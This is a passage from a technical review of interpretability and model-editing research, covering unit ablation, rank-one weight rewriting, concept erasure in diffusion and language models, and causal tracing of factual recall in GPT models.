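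These totals don't show what happens in an individual picture. To find out, Bau and colleagues took a real photograph and searched for activations $r^*$ from which the later layers $f$ would reproduce it as closely as possible. Every image the whole generator can draw comes out of $f$, so the generator cannot draw anything that $f$ cannot. Large human figures and the bars of fences were missing altogether from the reconstructions.

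The search almost perfectly recovered images that the generator itself had made, so a missing person is unlikely to be a simple failure of the search. This is strong evidence that the generator cannot produce a person, but not proof, because the search favours activations close to those the early layers produce, and activations further away might produce one.

### The units that a scene classifier depends on

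Ablation can test whether a classifier depends on particular units to recognise one kind of scene. Bau and colleagues did this in their 2020 paper with VGG-16, the scene classifier from the previous section. They zeroed each of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer, one at a time and without retraining the network, and recorded how much worse it became at distinguishing one scene class from the other 364.

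The four most important units for ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers then removed whole groups of units. They ranked the units on the training images and measured accuracy on separate ones, so that chance features of the test set could not influence the ranking.

| Units removed | Ski resort against the rest | Average for all classes, each with its own ranking | Correct choice among 365 classes, with ski resort's ranking |
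|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | – | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 53.0% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 3.6 points below the intact network | 2.1% |
| Chance level | 50% | 50% | 0.27% |

The first column shows balanced accuracy, so a network that never answered "ski resort" would score 50%. Measured from that baseline, the network's ability to recognise ski resorts fell by more than half when four units were removed and by almost 90% when 20 were removed. Keeping only those 20 preserved almost 90% of that ability, but the network could then recognise hardly any other scenes.

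Different classes share many of their top 20 units. With 365 classes and 512 units, the average unit is in the top 20 for about 14 classes. A unit for snow can help identify several winter scenes, while a different combination of units distinguishes a ski resort from a mountain road. The units that ranked in the top four for many classes had the highest overlap scores, and units that were important to one class or none were harder to interpret. This is a correlation within one layer of one network, but it suggests that a recognisable concept is useful partly because many classes can share it.

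Bau and colleagues also examined adversarial attacks, in which a change too small for a person to notice makes a classifier give the wrong answer. When an attack made the classifier label a ski resort a bedroom, activations fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees and rose in those for beds, sofas and people's heads. Over 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those that ablation had ranked as most important to the original or the false class. This result supports the ranking and doesn't depend on forcing any unit to zero.

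### Compensation and unusual activations

Suppose two units both detect snow, and later layers need only one of them. Removing one changes nothing, because the information is lost only when both are removed. Similarly, one unit in the kitchen generator predicts with 78.2% accuracy whether an image will contain a large window, but the generator also draws large windows when that unit is inactive, presumably using other units.

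Removing groups of units is a better test. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed units from AlexNet one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. On average, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 percentage points after five removals and by more than 40 after ten, while removing random units made almost no difference. This search takes earlier removals into account, but it may still miss two units that can fully replace each other, because removing either one alone doesn't reduce accuracy.

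Compensation can also develop during training. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues switched off a random half of the fifth layer's units in every training step. The network spread class information more widely across that layer, so removing any single unit did less damage. But removing single units from the fourth layer did more damage than before. A researcher who examined only the fifth layer would have wrongly concluded that single units had become less important in general.

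The value that replaces an activation matters too. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that setting units to their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero. A possible reason is that their networks turn every negative value into zero, so zero is a common activation, while a constant moderate signal at every location may be rare.

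The segmentation network used to measure an intervention's effect was trained on real photographs, so it may mislabel distorted images. In one poor generator of bedroom images, it matched units to "sky" and "ground". Bau and colleagues removed many such labels by ignoring units whose strongest images were unrealistic according to their FID. They used this filter when labeling units, but an ablation could also distort an image badly enough to mislead the segmentation network.

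### The dispute over selective units

Morcos and colleagues used ablation to ask whether units that respond mainly to one class are especially important. They defined the class selectivity of a unit as

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average for all the others. A unit with averages of 3 and 1 scores 0.5. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1.

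They then removed units one at a time and measured how much the network's overall error increased. In a small network that classified handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had almost no correlation with this increase (0.095). In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and there was none in the later layers. They concluded that studying highly selective units might be misleading, and that such units might even harm a network. They noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as snow.

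Zhou and colleagues, including Bau, reproduced the weak link with overall accuracy but found a different result for individual classes. When they removed a unit for beds from an AlexNet that classified scenes, overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 equally common classes lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.06 points, so it can be hard to see in the average. For more than half of the units in the fifth layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing a more selective unit tended to cause a larger drop in the worst-affected class.

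The largest of 365 changes will look impressive even if many of them are due to chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the test with random mixtures of units, which gave smaller maximum losses. They also trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's overlap scores, which class its removal would harm most. The classifier was right for 38.67% of units in networks it had not been trained on, far more often than random guessing among 365 classes would be.

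The 2020 study extends this reply from single units to groups. Removing 20 units left the network almost unable to recognize ski resorts, while overall accuracy fell by less than one point, so a small overall loss isn't evidence that the units do nothing. The study doesn't overturn Morcos and colleagues' finding, because class selectivity can still be a poor guide to a unit's total contribution. It also measures a unit's overlap with a concept rather than its class selectivity. A snow unit may have a high overlap score but low class selectivity because snow appears in several classes.

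A unit's readability doesn't reliably predict its total importance either. In the AlexNet experiments, removing units with higher overlap scores tended to reduce overall accuracy less, while in VGG-16 such units ranked among the most important for more classes. These results are compatible, because a ranking within each class ignores the size of the loss, but they show that whether readable units appear important depends heavily on how importance is measured.

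Ablation also cannot show whether a network needed to develop selective units. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) tested this in *Selectivity considered harmful* by adding average selectivity to the quantity that training optimises, to encourage or discourage it. One network trained on CIFAR-10 kept its accuracy when they reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5, and lost only about two percentage points when they reduced it almost to zero. A larger network trained on other photographs gained more than two points of accuracy with less selectivity. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy in all the networks they tried.

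*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes that class selectivity in single neurons "may be a red herring" for understanding how networks function. That goes too far if the aim is to explain a particular trained network. A network can learn to classify scenes without a bed unit, but the AlexNet that did learn one depends on it to recognize bedrooms. Selective units may also help during learning, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class selectivity is important in the first epochs, or passes through the training data.

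## Rewriting and erasing concepts in image generators

Switching off a unit changes a generator's images only while the unit stays at zero. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau and colleagues made lasting changes by editing a generator's weights, for example to make it draw hats on horses.

To do this, Bau and colleagues changed only one layer of the generator, and only in a direction that they derived by treating the layer as a memory. They limited the change because StyleGAN2, the generator in most of their experiments, has 30 million parameters. If all of them were trained to reproduce a few hand-edited pictures, the generator could match those pictures without changing how it draws similar objects elsewhere.

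### A layer as an associative memory

A linear associative memory is a matrix $W$ that returns a stored vector, the value $v$, when multiplied by another vector, the key $k$. If the keys have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, the matrix

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^T$$

returns every value exactly. Multiplying it by $k_j$ leaves only $v_j$, because $k_i^T k_j = 0$ for every other key. A matrix with $N$ columns has room for only $N$ such keys. With more keys, some must overlap, and the matrix can only approximate the stored values. The best approximation is the one with the smallest total squared error.

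In a convolutional layer, the key is the list of activations at one location of the incoming maps, and the value is the patch that the layer produces around that location. In one example from Bau and colleagues, the key has 512 numbers and the value has 2,304, covering 3 × 3 locations in 256 channels. The same key tends to match similar places in many pictures, so changing its value changes all of them.

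This view works best when each location draws its part of the picture independently of its neighbours. To find suitable layers, the researchers rendered small patches of activations in isolation and compared the results with patches cropped from complete images. The middle layers of StyleGAN2 and all but the first few layers of Progressive GAN were suitable.

A user specifies the new key-value pair by editing pictures. To put hats on horses, the user copies a rider's helmet from one generated image and pastes it onto a horse's head in another. The activations of the copied helmet supply the value, and the activations at the horse's head, just before the edited layer, supply the key. The user then marks the heads of a few other horses as context, which determines where the change will apply. The edit takes about eight seconds on one graphics card. The edited generator put hats on horses of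 various shapes and poses, although neither its training photographs nor its earlier images showed horses wearing hats.

### Deriving the rank-one update

Let the columns of $K$ be the layer's existing keys and the columns of $V$ their values. The derivation assumes that the trained matrix $W$ already minimises the squared error $\lVert V - WK \rVert^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$W K K^T = V K^T$$

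The new matrix $W'$ should also keep this error small, but it must map the new key $k$ exactly to the new value $v$:

$$\min_{W'} \lVert V - W'K \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'k = v$$

To handle the constraint, introduce a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers and look for the stationary point of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert V - W'K \rVert^2 - \Lambda^T (W'k - v)$$

The derivative with respect to $W'$ is zero when

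$$W' K K^T = V K^T + \Lambda k^T$$

Subtracting the first equation removes $V$. With $C = KK^T$, this leaves

$$(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda k^T$$

Since $C$ is symmetric, and assuming that it has an inverse,

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^T$$

Finally, multiplying both sides by $k$ and using $W'k = v$ gives

$$\Lambda = \frac{v - Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^T k}$$

The numerator is the difference between the value the user wants and the one the layer currently returns, and the denominator is a single number. The change to $W$ is one column vector times one row vector, which makes it a rank-one update. Its direction, $C^{-1}k$, depends on the new and existing keys but not on the new value. A researcher can therefore compute $C$ once and reuse it for every edit.

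In a small example, suppose the key $(1, 0)$ has occurred four times and the key $(0, 1)$ once, so $C = \text{diag}(4, 1)$. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. The user wants $k = (1, 1)$ to return $v = (3, 1)$. The steps are:

1. The missing part of the value is $v - Wk = (3, 1) - (1, 1) = (2, 0)$.
2. The direction is $C^{-1}k = (0.25, 1)$.
3. The denominator is $0.25 \times 1 + 1 \times 1 = 1.25$, so $\Lambda = (2, 0)/1.25 = (1.6, 0)$.
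4. The new matrix is

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1.6 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.4 & 1.6 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $(1, 1)$ gives $(1.4 + 1.6,\ 1) = (3, 1)$, as required. The common key $(1, 0)$ now returns $(1.4, 0)$, a shift of 0.4, while the rare key $(0, 1)$ returns $(1.6, 1)$, a shift of 1.6. The update shifts the rare key's output more because fewer stored pairs use that key. Over the five old keys, the squared error is $4 \times 0.4^2 + 1.6^2 = 3.2$. An update that ignored $C$ would shift both outputs by 1, for a total squared error of 5.

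A real generator layer also applies non-linear steps after the multiplication, so the formula for $\Lambda$ is no longer exact. Bau and colleagues keep the direction $C^{-1}k$ and find $\Lambda$ by gradient descent. If the user marks several context regions, the method combines their keys into one or a few directions. Meng and colleagues later used the exact formula to write facts into language models.

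### Edits to StyleGAN2 and how the researchers judged them

Bau and colleagues tested three edits on 10,000 images each. One opened closed mouths on faces, and the other two replaced church domes with spires or trees. An attribute classifier counted smiling faces, and a segmentation network measured how many dome pixels had changed to the intended class. To detect unwanted changes, the researchers hid the region they meant to edit and compared the rest of the image with the original using LPIPS, which measures how different two images look and is zero when they are identical.

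| Edit | Success with rewriting | Success with training all weights | Unwanted change with rewriting | Unwanted change with training all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed lips to open smile | 84.4% | 85.8% | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Dome to spire | 92.0% | 41.2% | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| Dome to tree | 48.7% | 10.2% | 0.03 | 0.31 |

The clearest advantage is that unwanted changes were smaller by a factor of about ten or more. The measures of whether the edits worked are rougher. The unedited generator already produced smiles in 78.4% of its faces, so the smile edit had little room to raise that figure. For spires, the test was only whether the segmentation network now labeled dome pixels as "building", which a plain wall would also satisfy.

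The researchers also asked people which of two images looked more realistic. Raters chose a smile edit made by training all the weights over the rewritten version in only 8.7% of comparisons. But they chose the unedited church over the one with a spire in 63.8%, so even a well-targeted edit made the images look somewhat less realistic.

Rewriting also removed a fault that switching off units could not fully correct. The church generator sometimes added text resembling stock-photo watermarks. A set of 1,000 images had 64 visible watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Zeroing 30 units that matched the text left none in the middle and six at the bottom. Zeroing 60 left four at the bottom but began to alter the buildings. A rank-one update removed all the watermarks, even though its training target was a single watermark that zeroing the 30 units had erased.

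One edit reversed a relationship between distant objects in an image. A Progressive GAN trained on kitchens added reflections to tables when windows appeared on the wall. Bau and colleagues took 15 pairs of images with and without bright windows, swapped the bright and dim reflections within each pair, and searched for a rank-one change to one layer that would produce the swapped versions. After the edit, adding windows made the reflections weaker. Changing one direction in one layer was therefore enough to reverse the relationship, although that doesn't mean the original rule was located only there.

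Not all edits were clean. An update that removed glasses from faces sometimes left the side pieces and the distortion behind the lenses.

### Rewriting a classifier's rules

The same update can correct a classifier's mistakes. Bau was part of an MIT project that used it this way, *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021). The researchers wanted VGG16 to recognise vehicles on snowy roads, so they took one photograph of a police van and replaced the road with snow. They used the snow's activations before the edited layer as the key and the original road's activations after the layer as the value, which made the edited layer treat snow as if it were road.

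This one example also reduced errors on other kinds of vehicles in real photographs of snow. The risk is that the classifier becomes worse at recognising objects that snow helps it identify, such as skis. On 246 test images containing snow, accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, or three images.

In another test, a note with the word "iPod" made CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classify household objects as iPods. Editing the model to treat the word as a blank area corrected all of these errors. Ordinary training could also correct many of them, but it often damaged other abilities, such as recognising actual iPods.

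For a larger comparison, Santurkar and colleagues automatically altered parts of existing photographs, for instance giving vehicles wooden wheels. They edited the classifier with examples from one class and tested it on others. With three examples, editing often reduced errors in the other classes by more than 20 percentage points, while ordinary training typically caused more errors than it fixed. They chose settings that lowered overall accuracy by no more than 0.25%.

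### Changing what a prompt means to a diffusion model

Diffusion models have since replaced GANs in much of this work. A diffusion model starts with random noise. At each step, its network predicts the noise in the current picture, and the model removes a little of it until an image remains. In a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion, the prompt influences this prediction through cross-attention layers, where two matrices convert the embeddings of the prompt's words into vectors that the image part of the network can use.

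Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, treated these two matrices as memories whose keys are text embeddings. Their method, UCE, edits a set $E$ of concepts and protects another set $P$. With $c$ for a text embedding and $v^*$ for the new value, it minimises

$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W'c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W'c_j - Wc_j \rVert^2$$

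The solution requires no training. Let the columns of $K_E$ be the embeddings to edit, those of $V_E$ their new values, and those of $K_P$ the protected embeddings. Then

$$W' = W + (V_E - W K_E)\,K_E^T \left(K_E K_E^T + K_P K_P^T\right)^{-1}$$

The researchers erase the style of the artist Kelly McKernan by setting the new value to the matrix's output for "art". They moderate nudity by using the value for an empty prompt. To reduce a bias, they keep the concept and add adjustable amounts of attributes such as "male" and "female".

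Unlike the 2020 update, UCE balances the new values against the old ones and does not enforce them exactly. In the two-dimensional example, with the five old keys as the protected set, it gives

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1.22 & 0.89 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix maps $(1, 1)$ to about $(2.11, 1)$, a little over halfway to $(3, 1)$. The change is in the same direction as before but smaller. A derivation in *SPEED* (2025) gives the two sums separate weights, so a researcher can favour erasure or preservation.

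Closed-form edits take less than a minute and can change many concepts at once. In one experiment, Gandikota and colleagues erased some of the artists on a list of 1,000 and protected the rest, then generated pictures from ordinary captions. The CLIP score in the table measures how well a picture matches its caption. Higher CLIP scores and lower FID scores are better.

| Artists erased | CLIP score | FID | LPIPS difference from the original model's images |
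|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.32 | 14.49 | – |
| 10 | 31.48 | 15.56 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 | 0.47 |

Erasing up to 100 artists changed the images but left their quality about the same. Erasing 500 badly damaged the model, even though the edit explicitly protected the other 500 artists. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists to generate good images. The edits may also have altered directions that the artists' names share with ordinary words.

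To measure bias, they calculated how far the pictures of each profession deviated from an even split between men and women. In the original model, 6% of the pictures of CEOs showed women, a deviation of $(0.50 - 0.06)/0.50 = 0.88$. Editing lowered the average deviation across 35 professions from 0.67 to 0.22. If every profession deviated equally, the less common gender would rise from about one picture in six to two in five. Biases can also arise from combinations of words. In their tests, "person" produced 50% men, but "successful person" produced 88% men.

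Later researchers compare new methods with UCE. *PIU* (2026) adapts it to remove individual people's identities from a face generator. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) includes it because it needs no retraining and works with different architectures, but notes that closed-form methods vary in how well they preserve unrelated features.

### Training a model away from a concept

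A few months before UCE, *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which, unlike UCE, involves training. ESD needs only the name of the concept to erase, because the original model supplies the training target.

The aim is to make an image $x$ less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept $c$:

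$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights, $\theta$ for the new ones and $\eta$ for the strength of the erasure. By Bayes' rule, $P(c \mid x)$ is proportional to $P(x \mid c)/P(x)$, so the gradient of the new log-probability is

$$\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x) - \eta\left[\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x \mid c) - \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x)\right]$$

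A diffusion model's noise predictions, written $\epsilon$, can stand in for these gradients. For a partly denoised image $x_t$ at step $t$, ESD therefore minimises

$$\left\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \Big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t)\right]\Big) \right\rVert^2$$

In each training step, the model being edited produces a partly denoised image for the prompt $c$. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise in this image twice, once with the prompt and once without. The difference between the two predictions represents the concept. The training target is the prediction without the prompt minus $\eta$ times this difference. Suppose one number in the prediction is 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with "Van Gogh". If $\eta = 1$, the target is $0.2 - (0.5 - 0.2) = -0.1$, so the edited model learns to move away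 from Van Gogh's style when given that prompt.

The choice of weights determines how widely the erasure applies. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, which depend directly on the prompt, and mostly affects prompts that name the concept. ESD-u trains the other layers and affects the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. When the researchers erased Van Gogh with ESD-u, other artists' pictures lost some of the same features. They therefore recommend ESD-x for artistic styles and ESD-u for nudity and objects.

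Thirteen people rated how likely a picture was to be by a given artist, on a scale from 1 to 5. The artists' real works averaged 3.85, and the original model's imitations averaged 3.21. After erasure with ESD-x, the imitations averaged 1.12, compared with 2.00 and 2.22 for two methods that steer the model only while it generates an image.

On 4,703 prompts likely to produce inappropriate pictures, Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated 796 images in which a detector found exposed body parts. ESD-u reduced that number to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which its developers trained from scratch on filtered photographs, still produced 417.

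Gandikota and colleagues also found that stronger erasure made generated objects harder for a classifier to recognise. With $\eta = 1$, ESD-u removed 83% of the nudity and lowered the classifier's accuracy by 7%. With $\eta = 10$, it removed 92% and lowered accuracy by 34%. *Obliviate* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in autoregressive image models, which produce a picture piece by piece. A stronger push away from the concept generally improved erasure but made the images somewhat worse.

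In tests on objects, ESD-u and UCE each erased ten classes, including "church" and "French horn", one at a time. A classifier then checked whether each edited model still produced recognisable images of the erased class and the other nine.

| Model | Accuracy on the erased class | Accuracy on the other classes | Accuracy on churches after erasing "church" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.2% | 78.2% | 73.8% |
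| ESD-u | 12.6% | 63.2% | 54.2% |
| UCE | 2.6% | 79.8% | 8.4% |

UCE did better on both counts. After ESD-u erased "church", the model sometimes still drew the building without its crosses. However, the prompts in this test named the object, and UCE works by changing what the name retrieves, so a low score shows only that the name no longer produces the object. The layers that draw it may be intact.

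The order was reversed on the nudity test, which includes many prompts that don't name the concept. The UCE paper reported a reduction of 64% for ESD-u and 49% for UCE. The earlier paper had reported 83% for ESD-u on the same prompts, so percentages from different papers can't safely be compared.

### Concept Sliders

Erasure pushes a model in one direction by a fixed amount. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, made the amount adjustable, so that a user could make a person look slightly older or much younger. Each slider is a low-rank adaptor (LoRA), a small addition to a frozen weight matrix $W_0$:

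$$W = W_0 + \alpha BA$$

$B$ has only a few columns, and $A$ has the same number of rows. With one column and one row, this would be a rank-one update, but here training finds both matrices. The user sets $\alpha$ after training, and a negative value reverses the effect.

The training target resembles ESD's, with two opposite concepts, $c_+$ and $c_-$, such as "old" and "young". A simple pair can also change other attributes, for instance if the model associates age with a particular gender. The researchers therefore repeat the comparison for each attribute $p$ that they want to keep fixed:

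$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c, t) + \eta \sum_{p} \left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, (c_+, p), t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, (c_-, p), t)\right]$$

Because both prompts in a pair mention the same attribute, its effect largely cancels. For the age slider, this lowered an interference score from 0.36 to 0.10. The score is based on pictures whose apparent race or gender changed. Removing the low-rank restriction raised the score to 0.19, and the visual difference from the original image rose from 0.06 to 0.23. Restricting the weight change made the edit more precise, as it had in the 2020 work on GANs.

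Sliders can also learn from pairs of pictures, which helps with features that are hard to describe. Gandikota and colleagues took a StyleGAN unit that controls cheekbones, generated faces with the unit turned up and down, and trained a slider for a diffusion model on the results. They also showed pictures generated with up to 50 sliders at once.

One slider was meant to correct malformed hands in Stable Diffusion XL. Raters found distorted hands in 62% of 150 images made without the slider and 22% of 150 made with it. Another slider was meant for general "repair", and most raters judged the adjusted image more realistic in about 80% of 250 pairs. However, FID, an automatic image-quality score, improved when this slider was moved the opposite way, towards more distortion, so a better score doesn't always mean that people will think an edit has improved the images.

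*FreeSliders* (2025) offers similar control without training, and works on audio and video as well as images. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) applies a related idea to a newer image model, switching the lights in a scene on or off by changing the sign of the adaptor's weight.

### From image concepts to knowledge in language models

*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) extended erasure to text. Its method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), uses the language model itself to classify whether a passage relates to an unwanted concept, then applies low-rank updates to make such passages less likely. The idea is close to that of ESD, which uses the original model's association between an image and a concept to determine how much less likely the image should become.

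They tested ELM on biosecurity, cybersecurity and literary knowledge. The edited models scored close to random guessing on questions about the erased subjects, while keeping their performance on unrelated benchmarks. The researchers also checked that the models still wrote coherent text, since a model that produces nonsense would fail the questions too. They report strong resistance to adversarial attacks, which try to recover the erased material.

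*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly aims to make a model unable to give correct information about a concept while keeping its other knowledge. Changing whole neurons can damage unrelated knowledge, so the method divides MLP neurons into finer features and removes only those related to the concept.

### When an erasure is complete

The easiest test of erasure is to ask for the concept by name, and a stricter test includes prompts that imply the concept without naming it. Researchers also need to test whether the model can still generate unrelated concepts. *TRACE* (2025) includes the preservation of those concepts in its theoretical account of erasure. By that standard, ESD-u's removal of "French horn" was only partly successful. Accuracy on French horns fell from 99.6% to 0.4%, but accuracy on the other nine classes also fell, from 75.8% to 49.4%.

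Even a model that does well on all these tests may retain some of the concept. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes a model's main behaviour from weaker traces that can persist elsewhere. Its mathematical argument assumes that such traces remain, particularly after guidance-based erasure (which fits ESD's training target), and concludes that the model still has some probability of producing the concept. The argument does not establish how large that probability is. A useful evaluation would also have to estimate it, under a wider range of conditions than ordinary prompting.

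The 2023 ESD paper went too far in claiming that its erasure "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Changing the weights doesn't guarantee that the information is gone, and the paper's tests mainly measured what the model generated in normal use. ESD still has an advantage over a separate safety filter, which anyone with the code can switch off.

Evidence from language models supports this caution. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) report in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* that erased knowledge often returns, and suggest that earlier methods overlooked the token embeddings. They added a step that removes the concept's features from these embeddings. In a relearning test, an edited Llama model's accuracy on the erased knowledge returned to 35%, compared with 70–76% for earlier methods.

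## Locating where a GPT model recalls a fact

Rewriting or erasing a language model's knowledge requires choosing which weights to change. Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. It uses the clean, corrupted and restored runs described in the first section, with noise added to the subject's tokens. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer gives the indirect effect of each hidden state, and these effects together map which states matter for recalling the fact.

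### The early and late sites

The main experiment used 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, answers correctly. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings, and the researchers averaged over ten noise samples per prompt. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run, a total effect of about 18.6 percentage points.

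| Restored activations | Token | Layer at the peak (counted from 0) | Average indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last of the subject | 15 | 8.7 points |
| MLP outputs of ten layers | Last of the subject | Centred on 17 | 6.6 points |
| Attention outputs of ten layers | Last of the subject | – | 1.6 points |
| Attention outputs of ten layers | Last of the prompt | Centred on 32 | About 8 points |

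Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer had almost no effect, so the researchers restored ten neighbouring layers at once.

A late site and an early site stand out. The late site is in the upper layers at the last token of the prompt, where it is expected to matter because the model computes its answer from the final hidden state there. The new finding was the early site, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, which is "Needle" in "The Space Needle is in downtown". Restoring one hidden state there recovers almost half of the total effect on average. However, an appendix to the paper gives a restored probability of 15.0%, which would make the effect 6.5 points and the share about a third.

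The effect also varied between prompts, which the average doesn't show. When the researchers picked the best layer at the last subject token separately for each prompt, the answer's probability rose to 19.5%. In some prompts, an earlier word in the subject mattered more. "Windows" was decisive for recalling the maker of Windows Media Player, and "Mitsubishi" for recalling the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, presumably because these words already identify the company.

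Meng and colleagues found both sites in two smaller versions of GPT-2, in GPT-J, and in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, though the peak layer differed between models. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first few layers also had a noticeable effect at the last subject token. The researchers suggest that attention may store more facts in these models, or that a model with fewer layers has to combine the words of a name more quickly.

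### Separating the MLP layers from attention

A restored state at the last subject token could help in two ways. The MLP layers above it might use it to retrieve facts about the subject, or attention might carry information that is already in the state to the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues tested this by blocking one of the two routes:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and store the MLP outputs at the chosen token.
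2. Repeat the run with the same noise and restore one hidden state at that token.
3. Hold the token's MLP outputs at their stored, corrupted values, so that the MLP layers cannot respond to the restored state.
4. Compare the indirect effect with the one from an ordinary restored run.

As an invented example, suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.10 in the corrupted run. Restoring a state in a low layer raises that probability to 0.40, but only to 0.15 when the MLP outputs are frozen. The indirect effect drops from 0.30 to 0.05, so most of it depended on the MLP layers.

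On average, freezing the MLP outputs removed the effect of states in the lowest layers but left most of the effect of states in higher layers. Freezing the attention outputs produced no such difference between low and high layers. This suggests that the middle MLP layers turn a representation of the subject's name into information about the subject, and that states in higher layers already contain the result.

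From these results the researchers hypothesised that each middle MLP layer takes in an encoding of the subject and adds properties it has memorised, and that attention in the upper layers then copies the accumulated information to the last token. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact. ROME was partly a test of this hypothesis, although a layer that matters for recall is not necessarily the best one to edit.

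### How the corruption, window and metric affect the result

The early site appeared with several kinds of noise, as long as the noise was strong enough to damage the prediction. It also appeared when Meng and colleagues corrupted the token after the subject, so it does not arise merely because the last subject token is the last one corrupted. But all these tests gave the model embeddings that do not match any real word.

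Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise to the subject with replacing it with a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". Using 145 pairs of prompts, they restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL at the last subject token. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but replacing the subject produced a much weaker one. When they varied the number of neighbouring layers restored together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise.

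One explanation is that noise disrupts the model's normal processing as well as removing information. Zhang and Nanda found some evidence for this in a different task, where GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain attention heads copy the name "Mary", and on clean sentences they give it 58% of their attention. When the names were swapped, these heads behaved the same way with the roles reversed. When noise was added instead, they gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the heads that guide these name-copying heads brought back the model's full preference for "Mary" after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

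Zhang and Nanda do not dismiss the results from adding noise. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave the sharper peak. A swap also tests something narrower than noise does. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both famous landmarks in European capitals, and the corrupted run keeps whatever they have in common, so restoring a state can reveal only the information that distinguishes them.

Using windows also strengthens the peak. With noise, restoring three, five or ten MLP layers together gave a peak 1.40, 1.75 or 1.59 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one at a time. Several layers may work together, or the window may keep corrupted information from re-entering between them. Either way, the result applies to the window as a whole. Ten layers are about a fifth of GPT-2 XL, so the tracing result points to a range of middle MLP layers and does not single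 out layer 17.

The third choice is how to measure recovery. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for two answers, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

$$\text{LD} = \log \frac{P(\text{Paris})}{P(\text{Rome})}$$

An example with invented probabilities shows how far the two measures can diverge:

| Run | "Paris" | "Rome" | Logit difference |
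|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.80 | 0.01 | 4.38 |
| Corrupted | 0.01 | 0.80 | −4.38 |
| Restored | 0.05 | 0.60 | −2.48 |

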